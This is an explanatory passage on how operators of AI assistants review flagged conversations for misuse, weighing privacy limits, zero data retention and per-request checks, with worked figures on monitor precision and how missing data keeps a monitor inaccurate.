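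An operator can limit the intrusion further by showing reviewers only the flagged passage at first, hiding names and account details, and recording who opened which conversation. Each limit has a drawback. For example, a reviewer who saw only the message about the mother's new address would not know that the shop's assistant had just refused, or that the system prompt had probably gone missing.

Some customers don't want the operator to keep their conversations. OpenAI offers approved businesses zero data retention, under which it doesn't store the content of their requests. This protects customers such as hospitals and law firms from leaks and snooping by employees, but it also means reviewers can't read the conversations later. For these customers, OpenAI adds checks on individual requests, which can return an error even in the middle of an answer. It can still limit a user or a whole organisation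 if suspicious activity crosses a threshold.

A check on a single request can usually cover the current conversation, but it can't compare that conversation with the text of earlier ones, and no person can correct its mistakes afterwards. If human reviewers confirmed 95% of the true flags in the example and dismissed 95% of the false ones, 76 bad sessions and 500 innocent ones would remain flagged, raising precision from 0.8% to about 13%. Without stored conversations, precision would stay at 0.8% unless the automated monitor improved. To match the reviewers' result, the monitor would have to cut its false-positive rate from 1% to 0.05% while still catching 76 of the 100 bad sessions.

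Exemptions can also make a monitor less accurate over time. Operators improve a monitor by labelling its mistakes, and they can't label conversations they never kept. If hospitals are more likely than other customers to choose zero retention, the data will include too few conversations in which nurses ask about overdoses, and the monitor may keep flagging such conversations. A hospital could make up for some of the missing data by keeping its own logs and sending the operator a few false alarms with the patients' details removed.
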